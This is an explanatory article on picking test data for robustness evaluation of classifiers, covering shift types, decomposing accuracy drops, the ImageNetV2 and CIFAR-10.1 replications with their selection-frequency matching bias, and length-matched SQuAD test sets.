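# Choosing evaluation sets for robustness testing: in-distribution, hard shifted and structurally matched data

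## What a robustness test measures and three ways to pick its data

A robustness test checks whether a machine-learning model still works on data unlike the data it was trained on. The simplest case is a classifier, which gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review. Developers fit the classifier to training data, which are examples with known labels, and then score it on test data, which are labelled examples held out of training. Test data from the same source and collection procedure as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Test data from a different source or procedure are out-of-distribution (OOD), or shifted. The usual measure of robustness is the performance drop, which is the in-distribution score minus the shifted score. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes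 the standard protocol for naturally shifted text, which applies the same metric to both sets and treats the drop as a measure of the model's ability to generalise.

Almost any data can count as "unlike the training data". A tester with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews can try it on film reviews, tweets or sentences that people wrote to trick it, and its performance will probably drop by a different amount each time. To interpret any of those drops, the tester has to know what else changed besides the source.

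### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of inputs that receive the correct label. F1 is for cases where one class matters most, such as fake reviews among genuine ones. It combines precision (the share of flagged reviews that are fake) with recall (the share of fake reviews that the classifier flags) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For question answering, *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) instead computes F1 from the overlap in words between a model's answer and a reference answer. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example (here, a fake review) scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

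Changing the proportion of fake reviews in a test set can raise one of these scores and lower another, even if the classifier treats each kind of review the same way. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of fake reviews and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. On a test set that is half fake, its accuracy is 85% and its F1 is 0.84. On a test set that is one-tenth fake, its accuracy rises to 89% and its F1 falls to 0.59. Its AUROC would stay the same, because AUROC always compares one fake review with one genuine one.

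### Three kinds of shift

Write X for an input and Y for its label. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define test data as in-distribution when the joint distribution P(X, Y) is the same as in training, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. Nobody can inspect these distributions directly, which is why testers go by source and procedure. The standard kinds of shift differ in which part of P(X, Y) changes:

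- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The training reviews discuss kettles and the test reviews discuss novels, but any given text deserves the same label in both.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. A faulty batch raises the share of negative reviews from 10% to 40%, while negative reviews read as they always did.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes. One website files three-star reviews under "negative" and another files the same text under "neutral".

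Definitions of these terms vary across the literature. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses "concept shift" for a change in what the labels mean. Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" and "semantic shift" interchangeably, and also apply them to the appearance of classes that were absent from training.

Real pairs of datasets usually mix all three, and the tester's own work can add to the mixture. Li, Liu and colleagues describe a paraphrase dataset whose builders wanted to stop models from relying on shared words. The builders balanced the labels among sentence pairs with many words in common, which may have changed P(Y) as well as the inputs.

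### Accuracy under shift and detection of shift

"OOD evaluation" refers to two different tasks. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) distinguishes them for document classifiers. One is labelling inputs that come from a new source but still belong to a known class, and the other is abstaining on inputs that belong to no known class. The paper studies RVL-CDIP, which contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. On documents from other sources, classifiers that used only the page image lost up to 28 points of accuracy, while classifiers that used the text lost 3 to 4 points. The image-only models' ability to tell familiar from unfamiliar input also fell towards chance, but that is measured separately, on a different test set.

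Detection can fail for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far the network's internal features for them lay from those for the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Telling cats from trucks does not require any feature that tells cats from dogs, so the network could learn its task without one. A classifier could likewise label every tweet correctly while carrying no signal that tweets are new to it. Detection scores therefore reveal little about robustness in the sense of a drop in labelling performance.

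### What a drop contains

Even a drop in plain accuracy has several components. Let S be the old test set and D the distribution behind it, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its distribution. Write A for the model's accuracy on each. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The three brackets are the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the sampling gap. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues introduced this decomposition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), when they rebuilt two image test sets. They write it with error rates, which flips the signs, and call the sampling gap the generalization gap.

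The adaptivity gap arises because developers reuse the same test set, S. They try many versions of a model and keep the ones that do well on S, so the score on S comes to overstate the model's accuracy on D. The score can therefore fall on a new test set that nobody has tuned against, even if the new data are no different in kind. The gap also includes chance error from the original sampling of S.

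The sampling gap comes from chance in which examples are drawn for the new test set, and it is the easiest gap to bound. A 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about ±1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/n), where A is the measured accuracy and n is the number of test examples. That is at most ±1 point with 10,000 examples, the figure Recht and colleagues give, and up to about ±3 points with 1,000. Matching datasets by discarding examples therefore increases the uncertainty, roughly tripling it when nine-tenths of a test set is discarded.

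The remaining part is the distribution gap, the systematic effect of moving from D to D′. This is what most people mean by a lack of robustness, but it combines the effects of new vocabulary, new text lengths, extra classes and different annotators. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides the gap further, into a part from changed inputs and a part from a changed relation between inputs and labels. The method first defines a shared distribution, made up only of inputs that can occur in both datasets. It then measures the change in loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) in three steps: from the training inputs to the shared inputs, from the old labelling to the new labelling on the shared inputs, and from the shared inputs to the target inputs. The middle step isolates the change in labelling because the inputs stay fixed. But the method requires the two datasets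 to overlap. If every training review is longer than 100 words and no target tweet is longer than 40, there are no shared inputs and the middle step cannot be measured.

### In-distribution, hard shifted or structurally matched

In-distribution test data share the training data's source, format and labelling, so a change in any of these cannot explain a low score. The in-distribution score is also the baseline needed to compute a drop on other data. But the test data also share flaws in how the training data were collected. Larson and Leach found that about 35% of the RVL-CDIP test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Most pages also carried identification codes from the lawsuits, and a classifier given only features of those codes reached 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing among 16 equal categories. A state-of-the-art model lost 11 points when the codes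 were removed. An ordinary in-distribution score would include any gains from the duplicates and the codes, even though these gains don't reflect skill at reading documents.

In-distribution scores can also hide differences between models. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tests probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. These probes predict whether the model's answer is reliable. Two probe designs both scored 0.63 in-distribution, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is ideal. When trained on other datasets, one scored 0.46 and the other 0.17.

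Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue for hard shifted data in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They object that earlier studies often paired datasets so similar that the supposedly shifted test was close to another in-distribution test, which makes models look more robust than they are. They recommend looking for dissimilar sources and, among the candidates, favouring the dataset on which the trained model's score falls furthest. This suits a tester who wants to know whether a model can fail badly, because it picks data on which failure is likely. The drawback is that choosing by the size of the drop favours anything that lowers scores, including sloppy labels.

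A structurally matched set is shifted data that the tester selects or builds so that chosen features of its form match the training data. The best reason for this extra work comes from Miller and colleagues, who point out that question-answering datasets differ in where the text comes from, how the questions arose, what interface the annotators used and who the annotators were. A drop in score between two such datasets therefore has no clear cause. Human scores also vary, differing by 10 F1 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, two well-known datasets. If people also do worse on the new data, a defect in the model cannot explain all of its drop. Matching removes some of these rival explanations, but only for the features that the tester thought to match.

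### Which features testers match

A dataset has many structural features, and they vary a good deal in how hard they are to match.

| Structural feature | How a tester can match it |
|---|---|
| Text length | Sample, cut or merge texts until both sets have the same spread of lengths |
| Class count | Merge or drop labels until both sets have the same list |
| Class balance | Sample the same share of each label |
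| Input format | Use the same prompt template and remove markup and links |
| Date of collection | Take texts from the same period |
| Annotation procedure | Collect new labels with the original instructions, interface and pay |

Length and class count are the usual properties to match, partly because a few lines of code can count both and dataset papers often report them. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the seven candidate datasets for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) have two or three classes, and the average length of their test texts ranges from 13.83 to 228.53, a more than sixteenfold difference within nominally one task. Matching the annotation procedure, by contrast, means paying people to make a new dataset.

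The number of classes and the length of the texts also affect scores. Class count matters partly because random guessing is right half the time with two equally common classes and a third of the time with three. The effect of length is harder to predict. *ALEE* (2026) tests whether embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, can distinguish texts that differ in the meaning of a single sentence. Average scores on one of its datasets fell by 9.4% from single-sentence to multi-sentence texts and by 15.4% from single sentences to paragraphs. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), longer excerpts were also associated with lower F1, though they may differ from shorter ones in other ways. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), however, reports a fake-news classifier whose F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922 after the researchers cut every article to 50 words.

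Extra sentences may be clutter in some tasks and evidence in others. In a review, each added sentence is another chance to notice that the customer is angry. A tester therefore can't subtract a standard correction for length from a drop in performance, and it is safer to hold length fixed.

Matching the number of classes can introduce concept shift into a dataset meant to reduce differences. For example, converting five-star ratings into three classes requires deciding whether three stars means "neutral". If the other dataset's annotators drew that line elsewhere, the same label will mean different things in the two datasets.

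### Splitting one drop into structure and content

In a hypothetical example, a language model is trained to classify long reviews as positive or negative. Its input includes the list of permitted labels, so a tester can add "neutral" later. The model scores 92% on long two-class reviews and 71% on short three-class tweets. The tester wants to know how much of the 21-point drop comes from structure (length and class count together) and how much from content (the way people write on Twitter).

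An intermediate test set can separate the effects of structure and content. The tester cuts reviews to tweet length and adds three-star reviews as the neutral class, and the model scores 83% on the result. Only structure has changed at this point, so it accounts for the 9-point drop from 92%. The further 12-point drop to 71% comes from changing only the content, which therefore looks like the larger problem.

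A colleague builds the other intermediate set by joining tweets from the same thread into long texts and discarding the neutral ones. The model scores 85% on this set.

| | Long, two classes | Short, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 92% | 83% |
| Tweets | 85% | 71% |

Now content changes first and the score drops 7 points, then structure changes and it drops another 14. Most of the same 21-point drop is now attributed to structure, though neither tester has made a mistake. Changing structure alone lowers the score by 9 points and changing content alone lowers it by 7, so the remaining 5 points are lost only when both change. Each tester attributes those 5 points to whichever factor changes second. This interaction is plausible because unfamiliar slang can do much more harm in a twelve-word text than in a long one with plenty of other clues.

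The problem also arises outside machine learning. In a paper on credit risk, *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, Mei and Lin (2026) give the example of a sales forecast, calculated as price times volume, of 2 × 16 = 32 dollars when the true figure is 1 × 10 = 10. Correcting the price first assigns 16 dollars of the 22-dollar error to price and 6 to volume, while correcting the volume first assigns 10 to price and 12 to volume. Larson and Leach describe the same problem in RVL-CDIP, where several defects occur in the same documents and their effects on accuracy are not additive.

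One solution is to average each factor's effect over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value, a concept from game theory. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to changes in model performance. In the invented example, structure gets (9 + 14)/2 = 11.5 points and content gets (12 + 7)/2 = 9.5. The answer no longer depends on who built which set, but the average hides the 5-point interaction, which may be the most useful thing to know.

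It also requires a score for every combination of factors, which means four scores for two factors and 32 for five. Zhang and colleagues estimate the missing scores by reweighting existing examples, which again works only where the datasets overlap, and they assume that the tester knows which variables cause which. Some combinations, such as 200-word tweets, are rare in real data. A tester with a single intermediate set therefore has only one of the possible splits, and should report which factor changed first.

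## Rebuilding the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets

To match as many features as possible, a tester can repeat the whole collection process using the original source. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled pictures that researchers had used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. They wanted new test sets so close to the old ones that accuracy would differ only by chance. All of the roughly 100 classifiers they tried scored lower on the new pictures. A year later, another group attributed most of the ImageNet drop to a flaw in the matching.

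### Copying CIFAR-10 keyword by keyword

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The test set contains 10,000 of these. The images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns. Paid students picked out pictures that showed the right object.

A new CIFAR-10 test set should match the original's mix of images within each class, as well as its ten classes. The most common keyword among CIFAR-10's airplanes is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would not match that mix. Recht and colleagues found each CIFAR-10 image's exact duplicate in Tiny Images and noted its keyword. They then drew new images from the 25 most common keywords in each class, in the original proportions. The keyword "tabby cat" supplies 1.78% of both test sets.

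They also copied the original division of labour. One author took the student's role and chose about 9,000 candidates under the original instructions, while another took the researcher's role and removed unclear ones. After they removed near-duplicates of the old images, about 2,000 images remained, and this test set is now called CIFAR-10.1. They ran no classifier on it until they had finished collecting. The test set had slightly too few ships (8% instead of 10%), but a rebalanced version gave almost the same scores.

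### Matching ImageNet by selection frequency

The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set, so Recht and colleagues rebuilt that set. The original validation images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for each class name and its synonyms, and sorted the results by upload date. They avoided Flickr's "relevance" order because it might depend on a classifier trained on ImageNet.

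"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" collected 208,145 candidate photos from the year after ImageNet's final release in July 2012, or from the two years after it for classes that ran short. It avoided the original collection period because few good photos might have been left, and those might have been near-duplicates of ImageNet pictures.

Many of the candidate images were blurry, unrelated to the class or otherwise unsuitable. ImageNet's makers had filtered their candidates with Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, and Recht and colleagues repeated this step. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and ticked the ones that contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of these workers who ticked it. Images of African elephants mostly scored between 0.8 and 1. Images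 of metal nails scored much lower because workers often confused the class with fingernails.

The original cut-offs for accepting an image were unavailable, and nobody could rehire the workers of 2010 to 2012. The team therefore slipped old validation images into every grid, so that the same workers rated old and new images together. They then matched the two sets bin by bin:

1. For each class, they sorted the rated validation images into five bins by selection frequency: 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on up to 1.
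2. They calculated the share of the old images in each bin.
3. They drew ten new images for the class in the same proportions. If 40% of the old images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that bin.

When a bin ran out, they used the next higher one, which affected 0.8% of the images. They also checked every image by hand over 33 rounds and replaced the bad ones. In one draft, about half of the great white shark images showed museum models or statues. This review raised accuracy by about 4 points, so it can't have caused the drop. The finished set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original validation images. By this measure, the new images were, if anything, slightly easier to recognise.

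### Lower scores in nearly the same order

Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set. The ImageNet drop was equal to about five years of progress. With five guesses per image, the best classifier from 2018 scored 90% on the new set, close to the 89% that the best 2013 competition entry scored on the original.

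The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. A straight line predicts a classifier's new accuracy from its old accuracy, both in per cent:

- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

An ImageNet classifier that scored 70% on the old test set should therefore score about 57.5% on the new one, and one that scored 80% should score about 68.6%. A 10-point gain on the old images thus corresponds to an 11.1-point gain on the new ones. This is evidence against an adaptivity gap, the part of a drop that comes from years of tuning to one test set. If later classifiers' gains had come from such tuning, they should have shrunk on the new images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every old score by a similar amount.

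A slope above 1 seems to show that better classifiers are also more robust, but a simple model that the paper offers suggests another reading. Suppose that each image has a difficulty τ, that difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that a classifier with skill s labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The classifier's accuracy on the whole set is then

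Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy puts it on what statisticians call the probit scale. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount and equally varied, every classifier moves down that scale by the same distance, whatever its skill. In percentage points, though, the same move is smaller for a classifier near 100%. Converting some of the published scores shows how much this matters:

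| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Weakest on CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 0.50 |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| AlexNet (2012) on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, the weakest classifier lost five times as many percentage points of accuracy as the best, but their drops on the probit scale are almost equal. A uniform increase in difficulty would produce roughly the same steep slope of 1.69, so the slope is weak evidence that better classifiers cope better with change.

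### Explanations that did not account for the drop

Recht and colleagues tested several other explanations for the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, where experiments take little compute. About 8% of the old test images had near-duplicates in the training set, while the new test set excluded such images. Removing them from the old test set would lower a classifier's accuracy from 93% to about 92.4%, which explains 0.6 points of a drop of more than 8. Retuning a classifier's training settings for the new images raised its score only from 85.3% to 85.8%. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones got at most 53.1% right, when guessing gets 50%.

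*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier report on the same project, describes adding half of the new images to the training data. Accuracy on the other half rose from 84.9% to 85.06% in one run and 85.36% in another. The report presents this as evidence against a large distribution shift, but the evidence is fairly weak because about 1,000 images added to 50,000 may be too few to teach a network anything new.

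The team also asked nine graduate students to label the images that classifiers found hardest, about 5% of each set. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images. The check is rough because it used only 115 new images, but it gave no sign that the new set was harder for people.

Human filtering was the remaining possible explanation, and the team conjectured that small differences in how annotators chose images had made the new sets harder for classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also attributes the shift in CIFAR-10.1 to changes in human filtering, as well as the shift in CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuild from Tiny Images with different annotators.

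### Three selections from one pool of photos

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues tested the effect of filtering directly by making two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates and changing only the selection rule. Threshold0.7 takes ten images per class with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages takes the ten with the highest frequencies. MatchedFrequency is the bin-by-bin version, which most later papers call ImageNetV2.

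| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old set |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team checked the labels in all three test sets by hand, yet average accuracy varies by about 14 points between them. That is roughly as much as it varied among all the convolutional networks (the standard design for image classifiers at the time) that came after AlexNet. Results from TopImages alone would have suggested that ImageNet classifiers generalise well.

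New images would need an average selection frequency of about 0.90 to be as easy for classifiers as the old ones, based on interpolation between the last two rows of the table. The old images averaged only 0.71. Either the old and new images differed in some way that selection frequency doesn't capture, or the matching didn't make their selection frequencies equal.

### How matching on a noisy measurement fails

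Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue for the second possibility. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would tick it, and ten workers give only an estimate of it. If the true value is 0.6, eight or more of the ten will still tick the image about one time in six. The errors are as likely to raise an image's score as to lower it, but they don't cancel out once someone selects images by their scores.

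The paper explains this with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A are rigged to always land heads, while those in pile B are fair. To "match" pile B to pile A, someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the coins from B that land heads every time, about one in 1,024. The chosen coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair and will land heads about half the time from then on. New flips are needed to detect the difference, because the original ten were used to select the coins.

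The old ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, while most of the Flickr candidates had not. A Flickr candidate with a high score is therefore more likely than an old image with the same score to have scored high by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues use a simplified model to calculate the size of the effect. They assume that true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), which covers values between 0 and 1 and has mean α/(α + β). Those of the old ImageNet images follow Beta(α + 1, β), which is shifted towards 1. Each image gets n independent votes, of which k are ticks. The tester accepts a candidate with probability proportional to how common its score is among the old images divided by how common it is in the pool.

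With beta distributions, that ratio is proportional to

(k + α) / (n + α + β)

An image with true selection frequency s gets ns ticks on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to ns + α. Perfect matching would require a chance proportional to s alone. The additional α is the source of the trouble, because it gives every candidate the same extra chance however poor the image is. The selection frequencies of the accepted images therefore follow a mixture:

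[n / (n + α + β)] × Beta(α + 1, β) + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] × Beta(α, β)

The first part is the target distribution and the second is the unfiltered pool. Take α = β = 2, so that the pool has a mean of 0.5 and the target a mean of 0.6:

| Votes per image (n) | Weight on the target | Weight on the pool | True mean of the matched set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 57% | 0.543 |
| 10 | 71% | 29% | 0.571 |
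| 40 | 91% | 9% | 0.591 |
| 400 | 99% | 1% | 0.599 |

With ten votes, the matched set behaves as if 29% of it came unfiltered from the pool. With forty votes, that share falls to 9%. But in every row, the votes used for matching would average 0.6, so the tester would conclude that the matching had worked.

Suppose that, under the same model, an old image and a Flickr candidate both get seven ticks out of ten. They would go into the same bin, but the expected true selection frequency is 10/15, or 0.67, for the old image and 9/14, or 0.64, for the candidate.

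The beta curves are only an illustration, and the real distributions have other shapes, but the direction of the error applies more generally. A set matched on noisy scores still partly resembles the pool it came from, and the resemblance is stronger when there are fewer votes. The matched set will therefore be too hard if the pool is harder than the target, and too easy if the pool is easier. A set that is too easy makes classifiers look more robust than they are.

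### New votes and a smaller drop

Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again by showing all of ImageNetV2 and a sample of the old ImageNet validation images to new MTurk workers, with 40 votes per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, each within 0.1 points. The new images were therefore 4.5 points behind, although they had been 2 points ahead in the original votes.

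Both averages are well above the original 71% and 73%, which suggests that the two groups did not measure quite the same thing. Engstrom and colleagues had paid more, had admitted only workers with a good record and had put more images of the right class in each grid. They argue that these changes should affect both datasets alike, since workers couldn't tell which images were old. They also looked for the bias in the votes that Recht's team had collected, where the set-up can't be the cause:

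- They matched images on five votes and kept the others as a check. The matched images averaged 0.71 on the votes used for matching and 0.69 on the others.
- When they reduced the votes used for matching from ten to five, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.
- When they first removed weak candidates from the pool, using separate votes, the matched set had nearly the same apparent selection frequency but accuracy about 3 points higher.

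The model predicts all three results. The last is the most telling, because with exact measurements the starting pool would make no difference.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how much of the accuracy drop came from the bias. They reweighted ImageNetV2 so that its selection frequencies matched those of the old set. With the 40 new votes, this reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but 40 votes are still noisy, so some of the bias remains in that figure. To correct for the limited number of votes, they applied the jackknife, which recalculates an estimate with one vote left out at a time and uses the changes to adjust it. This gave 4.6 points. Finally, they fitted smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and treated the votes as random draws from them, which gave 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The uncorrected drop was 11.7 ± 1.0 points, so by this estimate the bias explains about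 8 of the 12 points.

The correction also lowered the slope of the line relating new accuracy to old accuracy, from 1.13 ± 0.05 for their set of classifiers to 1.01 ± 0.09. After correction there is no clear sign that better classifiers gain more on the new images.

The figure of 3.6 depends on the shape of the fitted curves, although it changed little when the team used more flexible curves or fewer votes. The team thinks the true remainder may be smaller still, partly because some workers tick more boxes than others whatever the image, and the team's model ignores this extra noise. The old images have also passed two rounds of filtering, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones have passed only one. But some of the remainder could be a real difference between the photos. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), which uses AI models to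 find such differences, conjectures that the later dates of the ImageNetV2 photos may explain part of the drop.

Classifiers are still about 12 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, but the correction changes the interpretation of that drop. The original result appeared to show a large failure on images just as clear as the old ones. If the correction is right, most of the drop comes from images that people are also less likely to match with their labels.

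### Later evidence from trained people and extra labels

Some researchers treated the question as settled. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) says that statistical bias in the replication explains the discrepancy, and doesn't mention any part left unexplained. Two later lines of evidence complicate this explanation.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared classifiers with five of its own authors, who had studied the 1,000 classes for weeks. They labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in random order. Many pictures contain several objects, such as a desk with a laptop and a mug, so the team counted an answer as correct if it matched any label that experts had accepted. Each person's accuracy on the two sets differed by less than 1 point, while the classifiers lost 5 to 8 points. The least accurate person went from 91.9% to 91.1%, while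 a classifier that started higher, at 95.5%, fell to 89.6%, so high human scores don't explain the contrast.

The samples are small enough that each score is uncertain by a point or two, and three of the five people had reviewed the images at least six months earlier. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the new images are harder for everyone. It is compatible with the lower selection frequencies, which measure how readily untrained workers accept an image. An MTurk worker looking through a grid of 48 pictures may pass over an unusual terrier that a trained person would recognise. The correction shows how much of the drop is associated with selection frequency, but it doesn't show that the images are unclear or that a good classifier should fail on them.

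The other line of evidence concerns images with several valid labels. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 classifiers and found the usual accuracy drops on ImageNetV2, from roughly 6 to 14 points. When they accepted any valid label, the drops shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than 1 point. They attribute much of the original drop to the larger share of ImageNetV2 images that have more than one valid label, about 48% compared with 16% in the original ImageNet set.

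That comparison has its own measurement problem, because the extra labels for the old and new images came from different annotation projects. If the project for the new images accepted labels more readily, that would inflate the 48% and also count more answers on those images as correct, making the drop look smaller than it is. Anzaku and colleagues themselves cite much closer figures from Shankar's team, who judged samples of both sets and found several valid labels on 30.0% of old images and 34.4% of new ones. When Shankar's team judged both sets by the same procedure, the drop of 5 to 8 points remained, so extra labels are unlikely to explain nearly all of it, at least for the classifiers of 2020.

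The classifiers in all these studies are long superseded, so we can infer little about current systems from their particular drops in accuracy. The best one in the 2019 experiment had 82.9% accuracy on the old images, and the best in the 2024 collection were already near 89%. But the matching problem would arise with any classifier, because it comes from the votes and the pool of images.

### Features that testers count and features that they estimate

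Matching goes wrong in this way when the tester measures the feature with error and the pool differs from the target in the true values of that feature. The pool and target nearly always differ, since otherwise there would be no reason to match, so the risk depends mainly on how accurately the tester measures the feature.

Text length avoids this problem because it can be counted exactly, so a short passage can't enter the long group by chance. The same is true of the number of classes and the keywords in CIFAR-10.1. But testers can only estimate difficulty, clarity and writing quality from a few ratings or test results. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, point out that benchmarks built to defeat existing systems contain a higher share of difficult items, which is a good reason to control for difficulty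 when comparing them with the original data. However, a tester who does this by picking items with equal difficulty scores could repeat the ImageNetV2 problem. With three raters per item, the simplified model above puts more weight on the pool than on the target.

To fix this, a tester can check the match with measurements that weren't used to make it. The averages of 0.73 and 0.71 seemed to show a good match because the same votes were used to select the new images and to compute their average. Holding back some of the votes would have exposed the difference but made the matching noisier. Collecting more votes per item also helps, as does first removing obviously unsuitable candidates, provided that the tester uses separate votes to remove them.

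A program that scores texts for quality may give the same text the same score every time, so rerunning it will show perfect agreement even when the scores are wrong. Selecting texts by these scores favours those the program overrates. A useful check needs a different kind of rater, one that doesn't make the same mistakes.

Exact counting removes this bias but doesn't control for features the tester left out. The share of each listed keyword in CIFAR-10.1 is within a tenth of a percentage point of the original, and nobody matched the images on noisy votes, yet accuracy fell by up to 15 points. The keywords fixed how many Chihuahuas went into the test set, but two people still decided which pictures of Chihuahuas were clear enough to include.

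## Four SQuAD test sets with matched passage length

Just as Recht and colleagues rebuilt their image test sets from the original sources, Miller and colleagues rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a text dataset, and then repeated the procedure with three other sources. They kept the annotation procedure almost unchanged and matched passage length, so their four test sets come closer than most to differing only in content.

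### Questions with answers in the passage

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading comprehension. A model receives a paragraph and a question and has to find the answer, which is always a span, an unbroken stretch of words in the paragraph. For example, one question about a paragraph on the weather is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the dataset by hiring crowdworkers through MTurk, who wrote more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles.

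The two usual scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model answers "monsoon trough". The answer scores 0 on exact match. F1 ignores "the", so both of the model's words are among the four remaining in the reference. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the 100-point scale used below. Each test question has several reference answers, and the closest one is used for scoring.

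### Four sources and one procedure

The new passages came from these sources:

- **Wikipedia:** 48 new articles from the list of 10,000 that Rajpurkar and colleagues had sampled, in versions from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out.
- **The New York Times:** articles from 2015.
- **Reddit:** posts from January 2016, with the title joined to the body and a placeholder instead of each link.
- **Amazon:** reviews of home and kitchen products.

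Miller and colleagues sampled passages from each source so that their lengths in characters had the same distribution as SQuAD's. This match is exact, so it avoids the bias that affected ImageNetV2.

Newspaper paragraphs are much shorter on average than Wikipedia's, so the team added a step before sampling and randomly merged some paragraphs with the one that followed. A run of 300-character paragraphs would supply some passages of 300 characters and some of 600.

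Crowdworkers then wrote up to five questions per passage, and others supplied at least two more answers to each question. The interface, the instructions and the work record required of crowdworkers were the same as for SQuAD. Pay rose from $9 to $9.60 an hour to allow for inflation.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge two differences. They hired workers directly through MTurk because the platform the original team had used on top of it no longer existed, and each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. The papers also describe different time limits, with Rajpurkar and colleagues recommending two minutes for answering five questions and Miller and colleagues asking for one minute per question.

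The new Wikipedia set measures the effect of these differences. It has the same source as SQuAD, so a drop in score on it comes from repeating the data collection procedure, not from a change of source.

### Small drops on news and large drops on posts and reviews

The team tested over 100 models submitted to the public SQuAD leaderboard since 2016, without modifying them. The table gives drops in F1 from the original SQuAD test set, except in the last column, which gives drops for three people from their score on SQuAD's public development set. XLNet-123 is one of the strongest models.

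| New test set | Documents | Questions | Average model drop | XLNet-123 drop | Human drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 48 | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 797 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 1,969 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 1,909 | 9,885 | 17.4 | 9.2 | 3.0 |

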